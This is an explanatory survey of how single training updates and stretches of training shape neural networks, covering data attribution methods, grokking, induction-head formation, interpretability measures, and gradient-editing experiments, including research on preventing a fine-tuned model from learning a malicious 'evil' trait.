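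Rearranging the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal activations also became less alike when the changes were earlier or larger. The changes therefore seem to make the networks differ in function as well as in weights.

Speck and Shepard replaced their row about 2% of the way through training, after the period in which ResNet-20 was most sensitive. This may be one reason their barriers were low, although the networks and tasks are very different. Sensitivity doesn't always fall with more training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on two of their tasks, the most heavily trained starting checkpoint gave the largest barriers. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between the weights had little or no correlation with the barrier.

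At the start of training, both random noise and an extra gradient step caused large barriers. An early update can therefore greatly affect the finished model for reasons unrelated to its content, because nearly any small change at that step, including removing the update, would change the outcome.

### Injecting invented facts

Twin runs with larger models would take a lot of compute, but researchers can track how a model learns a fact over a shorter stretch of training. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo, an open language model, from saved checkpoints, restoring both the weights and the optimizer state. They used versions with one billion and seven billion parameters and inserted passages about invented people, places and events into ordinary batches of 2,048 sequences.

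Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or as paraphrases. Each of the 120 passages came with 15 test sentences, which were exact sentences from the passage, paraphrases of them, or statements that combined information from several sentences. After every step, Chang and colleagues measured the probability of the key phrase in each test sentence.

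The probability rose immediately after an update on a passage and then fell. Momentum spread the gain over several steps, so the full effect was measured as the highest probability in the following 50 steps. Exact sentences gained most and the combined statements least. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints that had trained on more data did not gain more than earlier ones.

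Forgetting followed a regular pattern. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

fraction lost between steps t₁ and t₂ = a × log(t₂/t₁).

The model therefore loses as much of the gain between 100 and 200 steps after the last exposure as it does between 1,000 and 2,000. For exact sentences at the middle checkpoint, the decay constant a was 0.25 after repeated identical passages and 0.21 after paraphrases. The identical passages gave a larger gain at each exposure, but the two methods had produced similar improvements by the end of the experiment.

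Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the immediate gain larger, because each passage had a larger share of its update, but the model also forgot faster. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if each gain disappears before the fact appears again. This would explain why language models are poor at rare facts. They extrapolated this idea from the forgetting curves and did not train models for long enough to test it.

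The rise and fall agree with what Speck and Shepard found, although these models were up to about 56 times as large and much further along in training. However, Chang and colleagues compared each model with its own earlier state, not with a copy trained without the passage. A sudden rise right after an update is clearly due to the passage, but a slow decline over 2,000 steps is harder to attribute because ordinary training could also have changed the probabilities of these phrases.

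### When one text spills into unrelated contexts

Both studies tested whether a model had learned the inserted passage. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured what else the training changed. They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of a language model, each ending in one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "ramen". One text described hurricanes as popular gathering places and linked joy with the colour vermilion. After training on this text, a model gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water.

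The paper calls this effect priming. The priming score is the keyword's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over prompts that share its theme but are otherwise unrelated, such as one about the colour of sand. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one prompt and stays the same on another, the score over the two prompts is 50.5. Prompts on a different theme also showed some priming, but much less.

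Sun and colleagues tested eight measurements available before training, including the text's length and the loss on it, as predictors of priming. The best predictor was the keyword's probability in its original context. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and very little when it was higher. The same pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

To test whether a keyword's low probability causes priming, researchers rewrote 48 of the texts that produced the most priming. The new versions introduced the surprising idea gradually, which made the keyword less unexpected. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence for a causal link, although rewriting a text also changes its length and other words.

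The size of the first push on the keyword doesn't explain the threshold. The push on its logit equals one minus its probability, so it is almost the same for a keyword with a probability of one in a thousand (0.999) as for one with a probability of one in a hundred thousand (0.99999). A less likely keyword needs more steps before the push weakens, though, so a difference could build up over repeated exposures. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in PaLM 2, where priming rose together with learning of the text itself over the first five steps. They found no such link in Gemma or Llama, and they regard the mechanism as unsolved.

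The experiment also doesn't isolate a single update. The models usually saw each text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples. Three showings spaced 20 batches apart were enough to produce the same relationship between surprise and priming. One showing in a batch of thousands would presumably have a much smaller effect.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Retraining a large language model once for each example is infeasible, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes, so most studies of influence use estimates. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which applies the first-order formula at every step that used a training example z and adds up the results for a test example z′:

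TracIn(z, z′) = ∑ ηₜ × ∇Lₜ(z) · ∇Lₜ(z′).

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, and both gradients use the weights at that step. A positive total means the steps on z lowered the loss on z′. The ideal version assumes plain SGD with one example per batch, an assumption that the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. To save computation, TracIn usually evaluates the gradients only at saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this can make it less accurate.

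Even with exact gradients, TracIn measures the effect of each step when it happened, not how much of that effect lasted. Suppose a step on z changes one weight, the learning rate is 0.1, and all later batches have a curvature of 1 along that weight. Each later step then multiplies the difference from a run without z by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, so only 12% of the difference remains after 20 steps. Near a saddle point with a curvature of −1 along that weight, the factor is 1.1, and the difference grows to 6.7 times its original size over the same 20 steps. TracIn can give the same score in both cases. A TracIn score for Speck and Shepard's passage would estimate the early gain, not the difference at the end.

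Influence functions come from statistics and start from the finished model. They estimate how the minimum of the loss would move if one of the N training examples had a slightly smaller weight, and extend this in a straight line to removing it completely:

change in weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z),

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. Suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its output, and trains on 100 examples whose targets average 0.6. With squared-error loss, the curvature is 1 and the best weight is 0.6. For an example with a target of 0.2, the slope at that weight is 0.4, so the formula predicts that removing the example raises the weight by 0.4/100, or 0.00400. The exact change is 0.00404.

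Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from the dataset, and their formula doesn't depend on when the model saw the example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from removing the example from one particular step, and notes that the same example can have different effects at different points in training. Only removal from a particular step concerns the role of a single update.

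### How well influence functions match retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested influence functions by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and retraining. The estimates were accurate for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. For five neural networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss was between −0.08 and 0.12 when the networks were retrained from scratch. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates ranked the examples correctly, and one near 0 means that they did no better than guessing.

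Most of the mismatch arose because the calculation and retraining answer different questions, rather than from numerical error. Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum. The usual calculation also adds a term that keeps the weights close to their values at the end of the original run. If that run stopped early, continuing to train without an example also improves the model in ways unrelated to the missing example.

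Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target, which is how the finished model would change if further training pushed against one example while penalties kept the model's weights and its other predictions close to what they were. For this target, the rank correlations were between 0.52 and 0.99. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for language models. Influence functions can therefore help find examples that support a prediction, but a high score isn't evidence that the model would have turned out differently without the example.

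Single retrainings are also noisy, because any small change early in training can lead to a different final model. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that averages over this noise. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one small GPT-2 model on all 1,024 training sequences and 50 more with one sequence left out of each, for a total of 2,550 runs. This average is a fairer standard for judging influence functions than a single retraining, but an example's effect in any one run may differ from it.

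### Estimates that follow the actual run

Other methods keep track of what happens to a change after the step that caused it. If training had left out example z at step t, the loss on z′ at the end of the run would have been higher by approximately

η × ∇L(z′) · (I − ηH) … (I − ηH) ∇L(z),

with one factor of I − ηH for every later step, each using that step's learning rate and Hessian. These factors do for all the weights what 0.9 and 1.1 did for one weight. The gradient for z uses the weights at step t, and the gradient for z′ uses the finished weights.

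Researchers call this unrolling the run. Unrolling doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. For runs that converge, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, unrolling gives the same result as influence functions.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested such estimates by removing one example from one update, continuing with the same batches, and measuring the change in the final loss. The formula above assumes plain SGD, so they derived a version that also follows the change through AdamW's running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured changes at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

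| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate that follows AdamW | Estimate that assumes SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Fully connected, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, further training on Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
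| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning on instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Basing the estimates on the optimizer used in training improved them in every case, by 10% to more than 300% in most. The remaining error came mainly from treating the effect of the change as linear at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the rest of the run. In both digit classifiers, the estimates were almost perfect for examples in the last few updates, even at the highest learning rate.

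Deng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used the estimates to choose training examples for the fully connected network. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's eventual effect but makes the estimate less reliable. Looking five steps ahead gave the best results at a learning rate of 0.01, ten at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

Speck and Shepard's experiment would be a hard case for these methods. Their learning rate peaked at 0.0006, six times the highest rate in the GPT-2 tests, and training continued for more than 9,000 steps after the replaced row. Nobody has shown that an estimate works under those conditions, which are normal for early updates in pretraining.

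*MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of models acquiring new capabilities, reports a similar limit for MAGIC, another method that follows the run. Over short windows, MAGIC's estimates predicted the effects of removing data and retraining. Over the full run, the numbers in the calculation became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting their size fixed this, but the resulting estimates failed the retraining test. Rankings of individual examples also did not carry over between runs, although broader patterns among families of examples did.

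## Mechanistic studies of many steps: how circuits form

A circuit typically takes many updates to form, so an update that means little on its own may still be part of a stretch of training that people can describe. To study such stretches, researchers usually save checkpoints, work out how the finished network performs a task, and look for the beginnings of the same computation in earlier checkpoints.

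### Grokking on modular addition

The most complete example is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 = 13 because the ordinary sum, 126, is 13 more than 113 (example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). Networks trained on such sums often show grokking, which means they fit the training examples perfectly early on but only begin to answer new ones correctly much later.

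In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW and computed every gradient from the whole training set, so each pass through the data was a single update with no sampling noise. The network quickly reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around the 10,000th update, then rose to nearly 100%.

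To explain the delay, Nanda and colleagues first worked out how the finished network adds. For a frequency k, it turns each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

From these, the output layer calculates cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113.

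A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71 with k = 14, the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 5 and 21 both score 0.998. The network adds the cosines for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, while these two wrong answers each score only 1.4.

A weighted sum of these cosines reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the finished network uses the algorithm.

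### The circuit grows while accuracy stays flat

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could define progress measures, numbers that change smoothly as a circuit forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies. It rises as the network starts relying on the circuit instead of memorized answers.

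| Updates | Phase | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Stays low | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Stays low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network moved from memorizing answers to computing them with trigonometry over 8,000 updates, while the training and test losses barely changed. Any method that judges updates by their effect on the loss would therefore give these updates almost no credit in total. Their role becomes clear when researchers examine the whole stretch with the right measure.

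According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the test loss stays high because "noise" from the memorized solution interferes with the general one. Suppose the memorizing weights give a wrong answer a logit of 6 on a new pair. If the general circuit raises the right answer's logit from 1 to 5, the network still answers wrongly. Once the wrong answer's logit shrinks to 4, the network answers correctly, even if the general circuit is no stronger.

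Weight decay seems to drive the growth of the circuit and the cleanup. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, PyTorch's version of weight decay would halve an update's direct contribution about every 690 steps. By the end of circuit formation, an update from the end of memorization would have 0.03% of its direct contribution left. The trigonometric circuit can give the right answers with smaller weights than memorization needs, so it loses less to decay.

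In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weaker weight decay delayed grokking substantially, and networks with no regularization did not grok on this task. Weight decay, the part of the update that doesn't depend on the training examples, was therefore essential to what these networks learned. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together with no delay.

Language models see far more data than models in grokking experiments and repeat it much less, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that the quantitative results from grokking have not been shown to apply to them. The survey does describe a similar mismatch between circuits and behaviour in some language models. In some, attention patterns for syntax formed before scores on a grammar test improved, and in others, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau.

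### Naming a step's role in hindsight

In principle, restricted loss could also help interpret a single update. To first order, an update advances the circuit if its dot product with the gradient of the restricted loss is negative. But this calculation could not have been done during the run at step 2,000, because it requires the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues found by analyzing the finished network.

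Working backwards from the finished circuit also misses anything that started to form during training but did not become part of the circuit. The finished network's embedding contains a sixth frequency that the later layers hardly use. An update that strengthened only that frequency would not count as progress under the restricted loss, even if it had looked promising at the time.

The measures are also specific to one algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that transformers can learn modular addition with two algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", and that explaining the training process in equal detail is an open problem. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

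Researchers can also find the phases with simpler statistics, without knowing the circuit. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes a similar network that trained on 80% of the pairs for 500 epochs. The post summarizes the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, then fits a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the measurements come from a few hidden states and estimates when training switches between them. Without using the loss, the model divided training into three phases that roughly matched memorization, generalization and convergence. These statistics can show when training changes, but not whether the network uses sines and cosines.

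### Decomposing the history of the weights

Another way to avoid choosing a circuit in advance is to stack a run's updates or checkpoints into one matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds the perpendicular directions that best reconstruct the matrix and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for.

The results so far have been hard to interpret. One informal analysis recorded about 2,000 gradients from a classifier of handwritten digits and decomposed random samples of 400. On average, 92.5 components out of a possible 400 were at least a tenth as strong as the strongest. This suggests that the gradients shared many directions, but the analysis didn't establish what any of those directions meant. Large gradients from early in training, or the average gradient, could account for some of the strongest components.

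The grokking network was a better test, because people already knew its final algorithm in detail. A decomposition of its weights at 400 points in training gave only five components above the same threshold. The strongest probably represented memorization, since it was spread over many frequencies and subtracting it from the network improved generalization. The other four involved few frequencies, but the researchers still found them hard to interpret.

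Part of the problem may be that SVD cannot separate circuits that grow together. Suppose one circuit grows along a direction u and another along v, and the weights at three checkpoints are u + v, 2u + 2v and 3u + 3v. SVD returns the single direction u + v, because u and v grow in proportion. SVD also favours large movements, but in Song and colleagues' experiments the largest part of the gradient mostly reflected noise or oscillation.

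### Induction heads

The induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences, is the best-studied case of a circuit forming in language models. After the tokens A B C A B, the natural prediction is C. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first marks each token with information about the token before it. At the second B, the induction head attends to the token marked as following a B, which is C, and copies it to the output.

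According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that these heads form abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training in the models they studied. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. To measure this, the researchers subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a passage from the loss on the 500th, which removes much of the effect of general ability. The overall training loss showed only a small bump.

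The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation to make every token automatically carry information about the one before it. One-layer models, which normally never develop this ability to learn from context, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good causal evidence about the circuit, but it doesn't show which updates built the circuit, because the altered calculation applied throughout training.

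### Why the parts appear together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined why the change is so sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of two labeled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a third picture from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to match the pictures and copy the right label. For a long time it picked between the two labels at chance, with 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose to 99.99%.

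Singh and colleagues used clamping to separate the parts of the circuit. Clamping replaces chosen activations throughout training with the values a working part would produce, so the network has to learn only the remaining parts.

| Parts supplied from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| Previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 updates |
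| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Adding a third weight to the two-weight network shows how this can happen. If the output is abc and the target is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to a is (abc − 1)bc. When all three weights are 0.1, the slope is only −0.01. When a is 0.1 but b and c are 1, it is −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output reaches 0.5 in 6 steps if b and c are fixed at 1, but takes more than 90 steps if all three weights have to grow from 0.1. The slow start is a plateau near a saddle point, like those in the earlier examples.

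Clamping also helped explain what delays the circuit's formation. Training with more image classes slowed learning to match but not learning to copy, while more labels did the reverse. Either change delayed the overall drop, so measuring only the complete circuit would not have shown which part was responsible.

Several heads in the second layer learned the same job. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy with the others switched off, and the others together did about as well without it. When Singh and colleagues kept only one head active throughout training, whichever head they chose eventually learned the task, although more slowly. Blocking the updates to one head might therefore leave the finished network's accuracy almost unchanged, even if those updates had built a working induction head. Singh and colleagues describe earlier checkpoint analyses as only correlational. Clamping avoids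 that weakness, but their evidence comes from very small networks and an artificial task.

### The local learning coefficient

Clamping requires researchers to know the parts of a circuit in advance. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure from a branch of statistics known as singular learning theory, does not. It describes how quickly the region of low loss around a minimum shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, ε, gets smaller. For small ε, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

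volume of the region ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. For a single weight with loss x², making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2. For a loss of x⁴, the region becomes only 3.2 times narrower, and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

A lower LLC means that the weights can vary in more ways without harming performance. In the two-weight network, the LLC is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), because only one direction near each minimum changes the product ab. The rescaling that makes individual weights hard to interpret therefore changes the sharpness but not the LLC. In large networks, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling nearby weights with noisy gradient steps.

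*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the LLC of transformers changes at about the same times as known developments, such as the formation of induction heads. Wang and colleagues calculated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer transformer throughout training. Heads with similar functions had similar curves. Those with low values tended to follow simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with higher values memorized more multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that may have other tokens between them. The researchers used the curves to find a multigram circuit that nobody had described before.

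This is an advantage over progress measures, which can only track a circuit that someone has already found. But a curve doesn't show what a head does, so the researchers still had to examine the heads directly. Estimating the LLC for each head also takes so much computation that the method has only been used on toy models. The definition of the LLC assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which usually isn't true in the middle of training. Most of the evidence is also retrospective, since researchers matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew about.

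### Following features across checkpoints

Sparse autoencoders can find nameable features in a network's activations, but an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another because the features' directions change. A crosscoder solves this problem by learning one sparse dictionary shared by several checkpoints. Each feature has a separate direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can follow it as its direction changes.

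*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. To see which features mattered for a task, the researchers estimated each feature's effect on the model's performance at every checkpoint and compared the sizes. For example, if a feature's effect were 0.01 at one checkpoint and 0.03 at the next, the later checkpoint would account for 75% of the total. They then labelled the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, using the texts that activated them most.

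Early features mainly detected particular tokens, while later ones represented more abstract concepts. This makes the changes between checkpoints easier to describe, at least for the chosen task. However, ten features per checkpoint is a small selection, and a label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly can miss what the feature does on ordinary text.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few directions in a layer are enough to preserve the model's predictions. They studied six layers in each of seven language models, at eight checkpoints per model. They split each layer's activations into candidate directions using four standard methods, including SVD, and gave each direction a weight between 0 and 1. Weights of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 on four directions, for example, keep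 37.5% of the total possible weight. They then replaced the layer's output with the weighted version and measured the model's predictions on new text.

With weights chosen to reproduce the activations, the median share kept was 73.0%, and accuracy fell by 0.37 percentage points. With weights chosen to preserve the predictions, the share was only 6.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.80 points. Much of a layer's activity therefore seems to matter little for the next prediction, so a large change in activations between checkpoints needn't mean the model has learned something useful.

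The 6.6% figure may overstate how compact the useful concepts are. These replacements had an error of 0.959, while replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. In one model, almost a third of the selections gave no direction a weight above 0.5. Each replacement also changed only one MLP layer, and skip connections carry information around it, so the predictions may have stayed similar partly because they did not depend much on that layer.

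Bernas and colleagues also measured how the loss would respond if each direction became stronger. Responses with opposite signs cancel when a training batch averages them. If the response is 3 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, the average squared response is 5, but the square of the average is 1. The directions that mattered most for predictions made up about 7% of the candidates but accounted for 49% of the total squared response and 75% of the part that survives averaging. The responses to these directions therefore tended to have the same sign across examples, although these figures concern changes to activations, not actual weight updates.

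The timing differed across the models. In the three Pythia models, replacing a layer's output disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 1.00. In EuroBERT-210M, a European language model, the effect tended to shrink at later checkpoints, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.62. The study used one training run per model. It did not follow individual concepts from one checkpoint to the next or estimate when any of them first became sufficient.

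### What happens between checkpoints

The gaps between checkpoints in these studies contain thousands of updates. The figures for Pythia-1B assume 2 million tokens per update.

| Study | Model | Checkpoints | Updates between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Pythia-1B | 3 | About 1,500, then 141,000 |
| Bernas and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8 | 19,000–28,000 |
| Bernas and colleagues | OLMo-1B | 8 | 193,000–291,000 |

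If induction heads form in Pythia-70M after as many tokens as in Olsson and colleagues' models, they form entirely between the first two checkpoints that Bernas and colleagues compared. Data from those checkpoints could show that the model had changed, but not whether the change took a hundred updates or ten thousand.

Even closely spaced checkpoints record only the net movement between them and omit any swings that reverse before the next checkpoint. The net movement may be the better guide to what the network learned, as with the central flows of Cohen and colleagues, but dividing it among the updates requires a record of the steps.

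A circuit's function can also change after it forms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes induction heads that later turned into heads representing whole tasks, and cases in which an algorithm survived but different components came to implement it. In some artificial tasks, the ability to learn from context appeared and then faded with further training. Studies that start from the finished circuit would miss the updates that built such a temporary ability. POLCA's search for sudden improvements doesn't need a finished circuit, so it could detect the ability, but it identifies only which examples improved, not the mechanism behind the improvement.

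## Interventions that change part of an update

One way to test a label for part of an update is to change the training, since even a complete record of a run would not show whether the label is right. If part of an update teaches a network X, removing that part from every update should stop the network from learning X and leave the rest of its learning intact. Song and colleagues removed parts of updates, but they did not label them and looked mainly at the loss. Rosser's steering experiments used labeled directions, but added them to a trained model instead of changing what it learned.

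Suppose a network estimates whether a photograph shows a plane by adding a weight *a* if there is sky and a weight *b* if there are engines. Every training photograph shows a plane, sky and engines, so the target is always 1. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises each to 0.5. If we delete *a*'s share of every update, *a* stays at 0 and *b* rises to 1. The network still fits the training photographs, but a photograph with sky and no engines now gets 0 instead of 0.5. The deletion works here because the network can fit the data without using the sky.

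### Goodfire's dissection of a gradient

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, published the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. The essay proposes using such tools to choose what a model learns from each training example. In its main illustration, a language model trains on text containing basic maths written in pirate speech. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths, but would also make it always talk like a pirate.

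To divide up the learning signal, Goodfire starts from the activation gradient, which lists the slopes of the loss with respect to a network's activations instead of its weights. It takes this gradient in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Each sparse autoencoder feature then gets a score:

score = average over tokens of a × (d · g),

where a is the feature's activation at a token, d is its direction and g is the activation gradient. Suppose a text has two tokens. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a dot product of −0.3 at one token, and is inactive at the other, its score is −0.3. A negative score means that strengthening the feature where it is already active would lower the loss.

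For the pirate text, the features with notable scores included pirate speech and arithmetic. They also included encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with either.

These scores describe the weight update only indirectly. Training changes activations only through the weights, so a feature may strengthen by more or less than its score suggests, and the score doesn't show what happens on other texts. An inactive feature always scores zero, so the method would miss an update that activates it. The features' directions also overlap, so their scores may not add up to the effect of the whole gradient. Goodfire itself calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

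The next step would be to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate speech. Goodfire reports that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns to express the concept another way. It says other algorithms can select which parts of an update to keep, but gives no measurements for the pirate example. It lists positive preventative steering, concept ablation fine-tuning and gradient routing among the methods that influenced its work.

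Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the idea. Its *Our Series B* describes "intentional design", the company's name for this programme, as one of two main uses for the software it deploys with customers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire announced the programme along with a $150 million fundraising round at a $1.25 billion valuation.

### Removing a direction and reversing it

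Projection can fail when a network has two routes to the same output. Suppose the strength of a network's pirate speech is h₁ + h₂, where researchers have labelled h₁ but not h₂. Both start at 0, the training target is a total strength of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output passes 0.5 after four steps of ordinary training. If we remove h₁'s share of every update, the network still learns the behaviour through h₂, which nobody is monitoring, and the output passes 0.5 after seven steps.

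In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on responses that gave malicious advice. To find an "evil" direction, they subtracted the model's average activations on deliberately non-evil responses from its average activations on evil ones. During one pass through the data, they edited the activation gradient's component along this direction at every layer and token. A second language model then scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

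| Training data | Component along the "evil" direction | Evil score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Evil | Removed | 89.6 |
| Evil | Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |
| Evil | Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 |
| Normal | Unchanged | 0.0 |
| Normal | Forced to strengthen the trait | 97.7 |

The same edits along a random direction made almost no difference, so the original direction is connected to the trait. Pushing along it can produce an evil model from harmless data, but removing the component along it barely reduced what the model learned from evil data. A label can therefore correctly describe what a direction does even if the model doesn't need that direction to learn the trait.

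Reversing the component worked far better than removing it, but it can't continue for long. In the pirate network, reversing h₁'s share makes h₁ fall by 0.1 at each step while h₂ rises by 0.1. The output stays at 0, so the error never shrinks, and after 100 steps the two values are −10 and 10. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues forced the sign for more than one pass through the data, the activations moved far along the edited direction and the model stopped producing coherent text. Forcing the trait to strengthen had already cut the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0 within one pass.

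### Supplying the trait during training

Defensive training methods temporarily add the unwanted trait to the model so that training updates move the weights less toward it. Positive preventative steering adds a vector for the trait to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to show the trait, such as an instruction to behave maliciously, during training and leaves it out when people use the model.

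In the pirate network, adding 1 to h₁ during training immediately brings the output to 1. The error is then zero, so training changes neither h₁ nor h₂, and the output returns to 0 when we remove the addition. Adding 2 makes the output too high, so training pushes h₁ + h₂ down to −1. A large enough addition therefore reverses the gradient and could weaken a trait the model already had.

Grant and colleagues measured this reversal in Qwen before fine-tuning. They calculated the average cosine between the "evil" direction and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. It was 0.0122 without a defence, so training would strengthen the trait. The steering vector changed the cosine to −0.0214, while inoculation prompts only reduced it to 0.0023. These values are all small, so the trait direction accounts for little of the activation gradient.

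Both defences reduced the trait, but they also interfered with harmless learning. To measure this interference, the researchers rewrote the evil responses in capital letters. An ideal defence would block the malice and let the model learn the capitals. They then chose settings at which the two methods interfered to a similar degree.

| Defence | Evil score | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
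| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation, with three alternating prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

At the settings in the table, both methods let through more than a third of the evil score and removed about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. Stronger versions blocked nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals.

The two methods differed more when the model was already evil. During further training on evil data, steering left the score 61.0 points lower than undefended training did, while the three prompts left it 0.7 points lower. A single fixed prompt worked better than alternating ones, but much worse than steering. This fits the pirate network, where a large enough addition pushes the trait down.

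The gradient component only partly explains either defence. Removing it during preventative steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, still well below the 90.0 of undefended training. Removing it during inoculation made no real difference (1.2 and 1.1). In further tests on six traits and four models, steering always turned the component against the trait, but the size of the change did not predict how well the defence worked. For example, the gradient shifted strongly for hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, but the trait score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

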